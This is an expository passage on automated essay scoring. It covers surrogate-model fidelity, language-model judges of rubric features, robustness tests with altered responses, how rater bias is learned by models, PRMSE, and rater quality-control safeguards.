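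The high figure for Expression depends on similar choices. Hemenway and Wolfe designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind, and nobody independently checked the list. They say the percentages depend on the list and the available features, and they do not treat the low figure for Conventions as proof that those models are invalid.

Better grammar features would test the first explanation, and lists by several independent experts would test the second. To test the third, researchers could add grammar errors to real essays, change nothing else, and compare the change in DeBERTa's Conventions scores with the change in raters' scores. This would test DeBERTa directly, without a surrogate.

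### Why high fidelity may not last

The held-out essays in the fidelity test were a random fifth of the same collection, so they resembled the essays used to fit the forest. Fidelity on them does not guarantee fidelity on essays written to exploit the model.

A surrogate model can reproduce an opaque model's scores on ordinary essays and still misrepresent how that model scores. For example, the opaque model might count words while the surrogate counts supported ideas. If longer essays also contain more supported ideas, the scores can match perfectly, and the surrogate will suggest that the opaque model rewards ideas. But pasting repeated text into an essay raises only the opaque model's score, so the surrogate's account fails on the essays for which the developer most needs it.

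Random forests also cannot follow a trend beyond the range of their training data, because each end point of a tree predicts the average score of the training essays that reached it. If the longest training essay had 60 sentences, the forest would treat an essay of 600 sentences as if its sentence count were about 60, regardless of how DeBERTa responded to the extra text.

A high overall R² can also hide poor fidelity for a small group. Suppose that R² is .90, the opaque model's scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the surrogate misses by a full point on the 2 per cent of essays that contain memorised passages. If fidelity on the other essays stays the same, the unexplained share is

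0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1² = 0.118

so R² falls only to about .88. Hemenway and Wolfe recommend studying individual responses on which the surrogate and DeBERTa diverge, especially when investigating fairness or unexpected scores. Developers could also calculate fidelity separately for altered responses and for each important group of test takers.

### Rubric criteria inside the model

A surrogate imitates only a model's outputs. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for rubric criteria in 25 language models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They used 75 rated responses from BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students.

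They first used ridge regression to predict human scores from the activations. At the best layer of each model, R² averaged .77 for the essay task, .63 for an email task and .43 for short answers. The models therefore contained information related to quality, at least for longer texts.

The direction for a criterion such as grammar is the average activation for good responses minus the average for versions in which another language model worsened only the grammar. Two trained raters checked the worsened versions. In the two longer tasks, different criteria had partly separate directions.

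The researchers next added a direction to the model's activations while it scored a worsened response. If the grammar direction controlled only the assessment of grammar, adding it should restore the score of a response with bad grammar much better than adding the vocabulary direction would. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2 per cent of the effect. In ten comparisons between criteria that the researchers could measure reliably, they detected no advantage.

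A model can thus contain information about a criterion without that information separately controlling the score. This is a reason not to read too much into a surrogate's list of named features. However, the sample was small, and Huang and colleagues deliberately used models that had not been further trained to follow instructions or to score, so a model fine-tuned on human ratings may behave differently.

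Huang and colleagues also describe how the Duolingo English Test limits this problem. The test divides writing into several components, and each feature derived from a language model affects only one of them. The developers can then measure how much each component contributes to the score, even if they cannot explain everything the language model does.

### Language models as judges of single features

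The second way to recover a readable account also gives language models a limited role. A language model assesses how well a response meets each criterion in turn, and a regression fitted to human ratings combines the assessments. AnalyticScore, the readable system in Kim and colleagues' comparison, works this way.

Bruno and Becker (2025), in *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*, used language models to score stories by eighth-grade students on five elements of narrative writing from the Common Core, a set of American school standards. One model wrote a rubric from 0 to 4 for each element, which Bruno and Becker checked by hand, and three other models scored every story. Bruno and Becker then fitted a ridge regression with no negative weights for each combination of the six prompts and three scoring models.

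The table gives the average QWK with human scores on test essays and the average share of the total weight that each element received.

| Judge | QWK | Context and events | Narrative techniques | Transitions | Descriptive language | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | 24% | 34% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .78 | 13% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | .58 | 19% | 17% | 16% | 47% | 1% |

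A writing teacher can read this table without knowing anything about machine learning. Gemma's weights look wrong because almost half the score depends on descriptive language and hardly any on the conclusion. Bruno and Becker would abandon Gemma as a judge because of both its weights and its low agreement.

The models that Pearson uses for these prompts reach QWKs of .89 to .93, about .10 higher than the best readable version. The true gap may be larger, because Bruno and Becker sampled the score levels as evenly as they could, and a wide spread of scores tends to raise QWK.

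The weights are also hard to interpret, because each depends on how well the judge assesses an element as well as on how much raters care about it. All three regressions predicted human scores for the same prompts, so the raters' priorities can hardly explain why transitions received 17 per cent of the weight with one judge and 30 per cent with another. Gemma's 1 per cent for the conclusion may mean only that Gemma judges conclusions badly. Even the two better judges' scores for the same element correlated at only .68 to .76.

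Bruno and Becker trust GPT-4o mini and Llama more because the weights from these models match their own intuitions about stories. But they had no human scores for the five elements, and they acknowledge that an earlier study by their group found low to modest agreement between people and language models on judgments of this kind. The language models' scores for the five elements might partly reflect a single general impression of each story. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) raises a similar concern about using language models to measure traits, particularly those without clear boundaries.

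### Checking the judges one feature at a time

Walsh, Ivan and colleagues (2025) compared language models' individual judgments with human ones in *Using LLMs to identify features of personal and professional skills*. They work at Acuity Insights, the company behind Casper, an admissions test that asks applicants how they would respond to difficult situations. Earlier research had identified qualities that influenced Casper's raters. Two people classified 162 responses on seven of these qualities, and five language models did the same without being shown examples.

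The last column below gives results for o4-mini, one of the models, after the researchers added detailed descriptions of each level to its instructions. All values are quadratic weighted kappas.

| Feature | Two people | Best model, brief instructions | o4-mini, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the social situation | .70 | .40 | .43 |
| States that information is missing | .64 | .66 | – |
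| Justifies the action | .79 | .44 | .48 |
| Is vague or unclear | .36 | .18 | .19 |
| Considers different perspectives | .72 | .40 | .43 |
| Disregards someone's concerns | .65 | .24 | .38 |
| Offers creative arguments | .51 | .31 | .15 |

A model matched the human level of agreement on only one feature, which particular phrases, such as "gather more information", could often identify. For most of the others, part of the problem was where the models set the boundary between levels. With brief instructions, o4-mini classified 22 per cent of responses as disregarding someone's concerns, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for the two human raters. Detailed instructions helped, but agreement stayed well below the human level.

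The company later used the same approach in a low-stakes test that gives students feedback on their professional skills. Acuity Insights' *Professional Skills Development Manual* (2026) describes 44 judges, one for each feature, three to eight of which apply to each question. Their average QWK with human judgments was .548, almost the same as the .550 between two people.

This is much better than in the earlier study, but matching human agreement is a modest achievement when people agree with each other at only .55. The developers also repeatedly revised the judges' instructions while comparing the results with human judgments, so the final figure may be somewhat too high unless they calculated it on new responses. Because the figure is an average over 44 features, some judges could also be as unreliable as some of those in the table.

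### Altered responses in a readable system

Walsh and Ivan tested how irrelevant changes affect this system. Its developers had built it with 26,571 responses by 910 students to 30 questions, so each question's regression had nearly 900 responses for at most eight features. Madnani and colleagues' content models had a far less favorable ratio, with 26 features per response.

For the test, Walsh and Ivan selected 545 responses spread across all the questions and score levels, altered them and scored them again. They report the change as Cohen's d, the difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 1.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale, so a d of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of a point.

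| Change to the response | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested added | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Formulaic sentence added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters changed at random | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters changed at random | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Matched with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
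| Matched with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating a response lowered its average score by 0.29 points, whereas it raised scores by 0.93 in the transformer model that Ravindran and Choi tested. Restating the scenario made responses 77 per cent longer without changing the average score. This is good evidence that the system does not reward length itself, but it doesn't prove that the named features are the reason, because the two systems scored different tests and used different language models. A fair comparison would run both designs on the same responses.

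The formulaic sentence was a promise to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". It raised the average by 0.17 points, and the standard deviation fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained more than strong ones. A judge looking for signs of respect may accept the promise as evidence of it, and a coaching company could write a similar sentence for each feature. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and they recommend further tests of formulaic phrases, alone and in combination.

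Spelling had little effect on scores until the text was barely legible, which is appropriate for a test of professional skills. When Walsh and Ivan had a language model reword the responses at different reading levels, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. Their conclusion that the system generally ignores the sophistication of the writing is therefore slightly too strong, although the simplest versions were also shorter than the originals and may have lost some content.

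Answers to the wrong question lost many points, but the system did not reliably reject them. It gave the minimum score to 35 per cent of answers written for a question on a different skill, and to only 13 per cent of those written for another question on the same skill. Walsh and Ivan therefore still see value in a separate program to flag unusual responses.

Walsh and Ivan compared the scores of the altered responses with the original scores, not with a second scoring of the unaltered responses. A language model may score the same text differently on two occasions, so some of the small changes could be due to this variation. For example, changing 5 per cent of the characters lowered the average score slightly (d = −0.04), while changing 10 per cent raised it (d = 0.09), even though random errors are unlikely to improve an answer.

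### An opaque judgment behind each readable weight

With this design, a reviewer can once again examine a disputed score. Suppose the regression for one question is

score = 1 + 0.9 × justification + 0.6 × perspectives

with levels from 0 to 3 for justification and 0 to 2 for perspectives. A student whose response received levels 2 and 0 would get 1 + 1.8 + 0 = 2.8. If a reviewer finds that the response briefly considered a second person's view, and so deserved level 1 for perspectives, the corrected score is 3.4. Nobody could make such a correction to an entry in an embedding.

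But the reviewer cannot find out why the judge chose level 0. Judges usually return a written reason, and an expert can check whether it fits the response and the rubric. Even a plausible reason, though, may have had little to do with the judgment. Bruno and Becker mention this risk when explaining why they rely on regression weights rather than a language model's justification of its own score.

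The design therefore leaves the separate features opaque, rather than the whole score. This is progress because developers can test a judgment about perspectives more easily than a judgment about the whole response. They can compare it with expert judgments, as Walsh and colleagues did, or remove every mention of other people's views from a response and check that the perspectives level falls while the justification level stays the same. They have to repeat this work for each of the 44 judges in Acuity's test. Where trained people barely agree with one another, as with vagueness, developers have no firm standard to test the judge against.

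Consistency needs separate evidence. E-rater's formulas give the same result every time, but a language model may judge the same response differently a second time. If its justification level changed by one on a tenth of responses, those test takers' final scores would change by 0.9 points. Casabianca and colleagues call for studies of whether scores from prompted language models are reproducible and stable over time, and for a record of how variation in those scores affects the reliability of reported scores. They also want developers to document the wording of the instructions, since small changes can make a large difference.

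The same precautions apply when a language model supplies only the features. If the provider replaces the model with a new version, the old regression weights may no longer suit the new judgments. The weights for Bruno and Becker's three judges were quite different for the same stories.

A system of this kind uses human judgments twice. For Acuity Insights, raters classified 100 responses to each question to check the judges, and raters also scored the 26,571 responses used to fit the regressions. With at most eight features, all tied to the skill in question, a regression has fewer ways than an embedding model to pick up the raters' irrelevant preferences. But its weights are still the ones that best reproduce the raters' scores, even if the raters gave some qualities too much or too little importance.

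## Which errors in the human ratings does a model learn?

Some of the raters' mistakes pass into a model that developers fit to their scores, and others don't. Mistakes that follow a pattern in the text can pass into it, while those that fall on responses at random mostly cancel out. To separate the two, write a rating as the sum of three parts:

H = T + B + E

T is the deserved score, the one that applying the rubric perfectly would give. B is bias, the error that trained raters as a group tend to make on a response of that kind. E is random error, which changes from one rater or occasion to the next and averages zero.

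Whether one rater's habit belongs to B or E depends on how the programme assigns responses to raters. Suppose one rater in ten marks half a point too low. If the programme assigns essays at random, a tenth of them lose half a point, but nothing in an essay predicts whether it will be affected. The average falls by 0.05, and the rest of the effect is random error. If that rater marks every essay from one test centre, a model can learn the loss from anything that distinguishes those essays, such as local place names. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend random assignment and want raters to know as little as possible about the test taker.

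### What least squares keeps

For a model with one feature x and a large training sample, the fitted weight is

Cov(x, H) / Var(x) = Cov(x, T) / Var(x) + Cov(x, B) / Var(x) + Cov(x, E) / Var(x)

The first term on the right is the weight that deserved scores would have produced. The second is the part of the raters' bias that the feature can capture. The third shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, because random error is unrelated to the text. The same split holds for a list of weights and for a neural network that minimises squared error, since the network approximates the average rating of responses that it represents similarly.

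If E has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the feature has a standard deviation of 1, random error in the ratings of n responses moves the weight by about 0.5/√n. That is 0.05 with 100 responses and 0.005 with 10,000.

Models with more weights need more data to average out the same noise. In ordinary least squares, random rating error adds at least Var(E) × p/n to the average squared error of the predictions, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of responses. With Var(E) = 0.25 and 1,000 responses, ten weights add about 0.0025, which hardly matters. The 769 weights of a regression on frozen BERT embeddings add at least 0.19, almost as much as the error variance of a single rating. A ridge penalty reduces this but also pulls the predictions towards the average.

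Experiments support the algebraic result. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work in which systematic errors in training labels did much more harm than random ones. In one of those studies, a speech-scoring model trained on near-perfect ratings did no better than one trained on noisier ratings. However, McCaffrey and colleagues report that ETS's fitted models are nearly always too inaccurate to use when two human raters agree at a QWK below .60.

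Which errors a model learns therefore depends on the form of the error and on the features:

| Error in the ratings | Example | Which models learn it |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's severity, random assignment | Half a point off a random tenth of essays | None, apart from a small shift in the average |
| Severity shared by all raters | 0.2 points off every essay | All, through the constant |
| Centrality (overuse of middle scores) | An essay that deserves 5 gets 4.4 on average | All that predict quality |
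| Preference for long responses | 0.1 points per extra 100 words | Those with features related to length |
| Penalty for a dialect | 0.3 points off essays in that dialect | Those with features related to the dialect |

A construct-based engine has no advantage over an embedding engine in the second and third rows, because any model can subtract a constant, and one that can identify strong essays can learn to give them 4.4.

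*The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* (Wind, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of this. It used real ratings from a large writing assessment to examine how effects such as severity and centrality in the training ratings changed the scores of automated engines, and concluded that the engines may replicate these effects. McCaffrey and colleagues cite the study for a stronger claim, that algorithms trained on human ratings "will reflect any biases" in the raters. That is true of severity and centrality, but whether a model learns a bias against particular kinds of writing depends on what its features can express.

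### A dialect penalty of 0.3 points

Suppose that a fifth of test takers write in a dialect that raters mark 0.3 points too low, and that these test takers deserve the same average score as everyone else. Code dialect as 1 or 0, and let R²_D be the share of its variance that a weighted sum of the features can predict. The raters' bias then adds this gap between the two groups' machine scores:

0.3 × R²_D

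If the features are unrelated to dialect, R²_D is zero. They then don't identify whose ratings were too low, so the model lowers everyone's score by 0.06 and the gap disappears.

If the model also has a feature that records one grammatical form, which appears in 80 per cent of the dialect essays and 5 per cent of the others, R²_D is .56 and the gap is 0.17 points. The penalty is also misdirected. A dialect writer who avoids the form loses only about 0.02 points, while anyone who uses it loses 0.24, including the 5 per cent of other writers. An n-gram or embedding model has many clues of this kind, which together could bring R²_D close to 1 and pass on nearly all of the 0.3 points.

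This seems to favour a small set of features, but a feature can itself be biased, for example if a grammar feature counts dialect forms as errors. Suppose that each standard deviation of grammatical accuracy adds 0.3 points to the machine score, and that these miscounted errors lower dialect writers' grammar values by half a standard deviation. The table shows the dialect writers' average machine score minus everyone else's, which should be zero.

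| Features in the model | Fair raters | Raters who mark the dialect 0.3 low |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar detector only | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Grammar detector and an exact marker of dialect | 0 | −0.30 |

With biased raters, the small model passes on about half as much of the penalty as the larger one. But if the raters are fair, the small model scores dialect writers 0.15 points too low and has no way to correct the error. The larger model can learn that these writers earn higher ratings than their grammar values suggest, and it adds the missing points back.

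If experts set the weights by hand, they would keep the raters' bias out of the weights, but the detector's false alarms would remain. A small feature set limits the damage biased raters can do, but its developers have to show that each detector works equally well for each group of writers.

### How large are rater effects?

The largest severity effects in recent research come from a study of both human and machine raters, *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025). The study analysed responses from 187 science teachers who watched three classroom videos and described what they noticed about the students' ideas and about how the teacher in the video responded to them. Three people, a model trained on human-scored responses and GPT-4 each scored every response 0 or 1.

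Scorers' severity varied with a standard deviation of 0.50 log-odds on the first task and 2.52 on the second. If an average scorer would credit a response half the time, a scorer one standard deviation stricter would credit it 38 per cent of the time on the first task and 7 per cent on the second. These figures pool the three people with the two machines, so they overstate the differences between people. They still suggest that severity matters much more when the rubric calls for interpretation, as it did on the second task.

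The trained model was stricter than all three people on both tasks, so a model does not simply adopt its raters' average severity. This may be because a model that must score each response 0 or 1 picks the more likely score. If raters would give credit to 40 of 100 similar responses, such a model gives credit to none of them. On the second task, the people's severity varied more from video to video than either machine's did.

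The best figures for ordinary school testing come from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022), which analysed 644,670 scores by 1,329 raters in an American English test for grades 3 to 11. The programme had mixed responses with known expert scores into the raters' normal work. On a scale from 0 to 2, ratings differed from the expert scores by an average of 0.15 points, equivalent to roughly one response in seven being wrong by a point.

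Raters, scoring teams and test questions accounted for little of the variation in accuracy. The responses accounted for much more, and features of the text explained part of that. British studies that Palermo reviews had mixed results on teams. In one, teams accounted for 8 to 16 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Another, on geography questions, found a small team effect with one method of analysis and none with a second.

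Drift is a change over time in the standard that raters apply. Palermo's raters did not become more or less accurate as a group, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day. His measure does not record the direction of an error, so it would show no change if raters began slightly too lenient and ended too strict by the same amount.

Halo effects occur when a judgment about one thing influences the judgment of another. If a rater has just read an excellent essay, the same test taker's second essay may get a higher score than it deserves. A model that scores only the second essay does not have the first as input, so it can learn this error only to the extent that the two essays resemble each other. A halo within one essay is easier to learn. If good grammar makes raters think better of the argument, a model trained on ratings of argument will give weight to grammar.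 The size of the halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things.

Some properties of a text also make it harder to score. Palermo cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which an essay's length and range of vocabulary explained 25 per cent of the variation in how easy it was to score. Raters were more accurate on shorter essays and on those with more varied vocabulary. This finding concerns the size of the errors, not their direction, so it isn't evidence that raters favour long essays. But because ratings of long essays are less accurate, a model learns less from them.

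### Removing random error from the evaluation

Machine scores may agree poorly with human ratings because the model is bad or because the ratings are noisy. PRMSE separates these possibilities by using responses that two raters scored independently. The error-free human score, A = T + B, is the average of all the ratings that trained raters might give a response. Psychometricians call it the human true score, although it includes any bias that the raters share.

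The two ratings are then H₁ = A + E₁ and H₂ = A + E₂. Subtracting one from the other removes A, and since the two errors are independent and equally variable,

average of (H₁ − H₂)² = 2 Var(E)

Half the average squared difference between raters is therefore an estimate of the error variance. Random error inflates both the variance of the ratings and the model's squared error against them by this same amount:

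Var(H) = Var(A) + Var(E)

average of (M − H)² = average of (M − A)² + Var(E)

PRMSE compares the model's error with the variance after removing Var(E) from each:

PRMSE = 1 − [average of (M − H)² − Var(E)] / [Var(H) − Var(E)]

Suppose that two raters score 1,000 responses. They agree on 560, differ by one point on 420 and differ by two points on 20. The average squared difference is (420 + 80)/1,000 = 0.50, so the error variance is 0.25. If the ratings have a variance of 1.0 and the model's average squared error against single ratings is 0.40, then

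R² = 1 − 0.40/1.0 = .60

PRMSE = 1 − (0.40 − 0.25)/(1.0 − 0.25) = 1 − 0.15/0.75 = .80

A model that predicted the error-free score perfectly would have an R² of only .75 against single ratings, because a quarter of their variance is noise. PRMSE is the actual model's R² divided by that maximum, or .60/.75 = .80.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on simulated data, where they knew the error-free scores. They created 10,000 responses, 200 raters in four groups with different levels of agreement, and 25 scoring systems of varying quality. One system had an R² of .80 against the error-free scores. Against the average of two raters, its R² ranged from .43 with the least consistent raters to .71 with the most consistent, even though the system's scores did not change. Its PRMSE stayed between .76 and .82.

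The simulation also casts doubt on a common rule of thumb, that human–machine agreement should be no more than .10 below agreement between two raters. Loukina and colleagues evaluated different systems against different pairs of raters. When they ranked the systems by this difference, some nearly perfect systems came out below mediocre ones, whereas ranking by PRMSE gave the correct order.

PRMSE needs a fairly large double-rated sample. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above .65. The number of double-rated responses matters, not their percentage of all responses. In the example above, chance variation in the estimate of Var(E) alone would put PRMSE between about .73 and .88 with 100 double-rated responses, and between .78 and .83 with 1,000. With 100 responses and inconsistent raters, some simulated values reached 1.6,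 although a true share of variance cannot exceed 1.

The double-rated responses also have to be a random sample. If they are, the formula still works when errors differ between long and short essays, because it uses the average error. But if supervisors send mainly difficult essays for a second rating, the estimate of Var(E) will be too large and the model will look better than it is.

McCaffrey and colleagues suggest .70 as the usual minimum for PRMSE, and about .95 when programmes want to use machine and human scores interchangeably. These thresholds are conventions, and Casabianca et al. point out in *PRMSE for Automated Scores* that no criterion for a large enough PRMSE is widely accepted.

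Errors of scale also lower PRMSE. If the model in the example scored every response half a point too high, its squared error would rise by 0.25 and its PRMSE would fall to about .47, even though it would still rank the responses in the same order. When a programme rescales the machine scores anyway, McCaffrey and colleagues prefer the squared correlation between machine scores and ratings, divided by the reliability of the ratings. Adding half a point to every machine score does not change that figure.

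### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

PRMSE removes E from the comparison but not B. A bias that two raters share cancels in H₁ − H₂, so it adds nothing to the estimated error. If the model has learned the same bias, it also cancels in M − H, and R² and PRMSE then measure accuracy against the biased ratings as if those ratings were correct.

R² and PRMSE can even fall when a developer repairs the model. Suppose the model in the example has learned the whole dialect penalty, and the developer adds 0.3 points to the scores of the 20% of test takers who write in that dialect. Their scores are now fair but average 0.3 points above the ratings. The mean squared error rises by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, R² falls from .60 to .58, and PRMSE falls from .80 to .78.

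The usual fairness check has the same flaw. Testing programmes calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores for each group, and investigate values above 0.10 or 0.15. For the dialect writers, the biased model passes with an SMD of 0, while the repaired model fails with 0.30. Newer methods that compare groups at the same level of the error-free human score share this flaw, because that score still includes the bias.

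To find a bias that raters share, a programme needs information that does not depend on their ordinary judgments. It could have experts write the same answer in two dialects and mix both versions into the raters' work. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each version gets 50 ratings, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.10, so a penalty of 0.3 would be easy to detect. Using several answers would be better than using one, because a single pair may differ in something besides dialect.

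### Controlling the quality of the ratings

Agreement statistics cannot detect these errors afterwards, so programmes have to prevent as many as they can while people are rating. The table compares the safeguards in the programme Palermo studied with those in McCaffrey and colleagues' two fictitious tests. The figures for the fictitious tests are illustrations rather than standards.

| Safeguard | Palermo's programme | Fictitious writing test | Fictitious social studies test |
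|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars mixed into normal work | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Responses with a second rating | 15% | 5% | All in the field test |
| Raters per supervisor | – | 12 | 6 |
| QWK between raters that prompts action | – | Outside .73–.83, the recent range | Below .75 |
| QWK with exemplar scores that prompts action | – | Outside .78–.85, the recent range | Below .80 |

Rater training comes before all of these. The exemplars that raters study should include unusual, hard-to-score responses. McCaffrey and colleagues also want training to help raters recognise their own biases, and they cite studies in which good training removed such biases. They ask for exemplars from test takers of different backgrounds, because raters who see only one style of strong answer learn to expect it. The experts who agree on the exemplars' scores can also be biased, in which case training passes their biases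 on to raters.

Raters then have to pass a qualifying test. In Palermo's programme, they had to match the expert score on 70 per cent of the responses in at least one of two sets of ten, and they failed a set if any score was two points off. Such short tests let many weak raters through. Leaving aside the rule about two-point errors, a rater who is right only 60 per cent of the time has a 38 per cent chance of getting seven or more out of ten, and a 62 per cent chance of doing so at least once in two tries. Even so, results on the qualifying test predicted accuracy in later work, while experience and education did not. A longer test would be more useful than stricter requirements for experience or education.

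A seeded exemplar has an agreed score, so it can show that all the raters have become too strict, whereas a second rating shows only how far two raters disagree. Exemplars can also be faulty, so in the fictitious writing test an exemplar is reviewed if fewer than 60 per cent of raters match its agreed score or at least 3 per cent are far from it.

To check for drift, raters for the same test rescore 2,000 essays from the past three years, mixed in with new ones. The 2,000 include at least 25 essays at each score level. A difference of more than 0.25 between the new average at any level and the old score triggers an investigation. This rule would raise false alarms at the ends of the scale. Some essays that received a 1 were unlucky in their rater, and these tend to score higher the second time. If the average is 3 and the ratings have a reliability of .79, the essays first rated 1 should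 average about 1.4 on rescoring even without drift. It would be fairer to compare the new ratings with the second ratings that such essays received in their original year.

Programmes can add extra responses from small groups to the training sample, or give their responses more weight, so that these groups are well enough represented. Casabianca and colleagues recommend considering both, because groups may respond in different styles that an engine has to learn to score. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that this can make scores less accurate for test takers as a whole. If the ratings are biased against a group, the model also learns that bias more strongly, because it has more examples of it.

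For that reason Casabianca and colleagues want developers to examine the fairness of the ratings before training. They suggest comparing rater agreement for each group of test takers with rater agreement overall. They also suggest checking whether equally able people from different groups get different scores on a question, first with the human ratings and then with the machine scores. This second check can expose a bias that raters and machine share if developers measure ability with other parts of the test, such as multiple-choice questions.

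All these comparisons need enough people in each group. If the model's mean squared error against ratings is 0.40, a group's average difference between machine and human scores has a standard error of √(0.40/n). With 20 test takers, the standard error is 0.14, which makes a limit of 0.10 or 0.15 on that difference almost meaningless. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires about 160 test takers.

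Human raters have to keep scoring a sample of responses after the engine goes into use. Test takers may begin to write in ways not found in the training sample, and only new ratings will show whether the engine scores those responses accurately. The engine can also help check the raters, because it always gives the same text the same score. If ratings fall by 0.2 points relative to the machine scores, the raters may have become stricter, or test takers may have found something that the engine scores too highly. Having the raters rescore old essays can distinguish between these two explanations.

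### Evidence from outside the ratings

Another approach is to compare automated and human scores with something other than ratings of the test essays. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) did this for the GRE writing test in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*. They argued that high agreement between people and e-rater might partly reflect "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation", and gave essay length as a possible example in early systems.

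About 900 prospective graduate students each wrote two essays. They also supplied two pieces of writing from their undergraduate courses and reported their grades, achievements and opinions of their own writing. The table gives some of the correlations between these indicators and the test scores.

| Indicator of writing skill | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
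| Course writing, graded by trained readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| The same writing, graded by professors | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Comparison of oneself with peers | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Achievements such as publications | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

E-rater's scores predicted most indicators less well than even a single reader's scores did. Powers and colleagues took the broadly similar pattern of predictions as evidence that human and automated scoring reflect similar aspects of writing. One reader's scores combined with e-rater's came close to two readers' scores in predicting grades, but not in predicting course writing.

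All the correlations are low, partly because the indicators are unreliable. The two pieces of course writing together had an estimated reliability of .57. Correcting for this raises their correlation with the two readers' scores from .38 to about .50, and with e-rater's scores from .24 to about .32. People's comparisons of themselves with their peers had an estimated reliability of only .19.

Readers' advantage over e-rater also varies with who graded the writing. In the first two rows, which cover the same pieces, readers' correlation with the grades is .14 higher than e-rater's when trained readers did the grading and only .04 higher when professors did. Trained readers may share habits that professors do not have, which would raise the correlation between their scores without showing better judgment of writing. Professors' grades may also be noisier, which would shrink both correlations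 and the gap between them. Readers also lead on course grades, .34 to .27, which suggests that shared habits do not explain the whole advantage.

The study put e-rater at a disadvantage because it used the early version, which normally needed at least 250 training essays per question, and had only 101 to 149. Powers and colleagues also suggest that e-rater's narrower range of scores lowered its correlations, and that stretching the scores would have raised them. Stretching alone cannot change a correlation, although a finer scale with less rounding might.

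Automated scores can correlate more strongly than human scores with a separate measure of students' knowledge. Powers and colleagues cite a study by Landauer and others in which students wrote essays on a topic and took a short-answer test of their knowledge of it. Human scores for the essays correlated at .70 with the test, and scores from a program that compared word meanings correlated at .81.

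Outside measures could be used to train a model as well as test it. ETS's *Systems and methods for generating automated evaluation models*, a patent filing that goes back to applications from 2013, proposes fitting the weights to measures that do not come from the training essays, such as scores on another test, course grades or a portfolio score based on several other pieces of writing. The proposal is a response to possible bias in the ratings. According to the filing, length may influence raters too much, and a model trained on their scores then encourages padding. This emphasis on length may also disadvantage some groups. The filing gives the example of Arabic speakers who may write less because they are unused to writing from left to right.

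The filing describes three ways to do this. The external measure can replace the human ratings as the target, or both can serve as targets together. The ratings can also join the features as predictors of the external measure during training, after which the developer drops them from the model. With this third method, each feature's weight reflects only what the feature adds once the rating is known. If raters already take full account of grammar, the grammar feature will get little weight, and grammar will have little effect on the model's scores once the ratings are dropped.

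The main objection to all three is that an external measure has its own biases. The same algebra applies, with the measure's bias in place of the raters'. If the people who grade the portfolios also mark writing in the dialect 0.3 points low, the model learns the same penalty. Course grades may reflect earlier schooling, which features such as vocabulary can pick up. A multiple-choice grammar test would favour the features that resemble it, and the essay score would then add less to what the test already showed.

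Noise is the other difficulty. The sample needed for equally precise weights grows roughly with (1 − r²)/r², where r is the model's correlation with its target. In the GRE study, e-rater correlated at .74 with the readers' scores and at .24 with the graded course writing. By that formula, training on the course writing would take about twenty times as many test takers as training on the readers' scores. The actual factor would be somewhat smaller, because a model fitted to the course writing should predict it better than e-rater did. The filing's example training samples of 50 or 100 individuals would be far too small for a target this noisy.

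McCaffrey and colleagues accept that developers could use targets other than ratings. They would choose a target by its link to the construct, relevance to the test takers and quality of measurement, and a portfolio with several careful ratings might do well on all three. But in 2021, ETS still built and evaluated all its scoring engines by how well they predicted human ratings.
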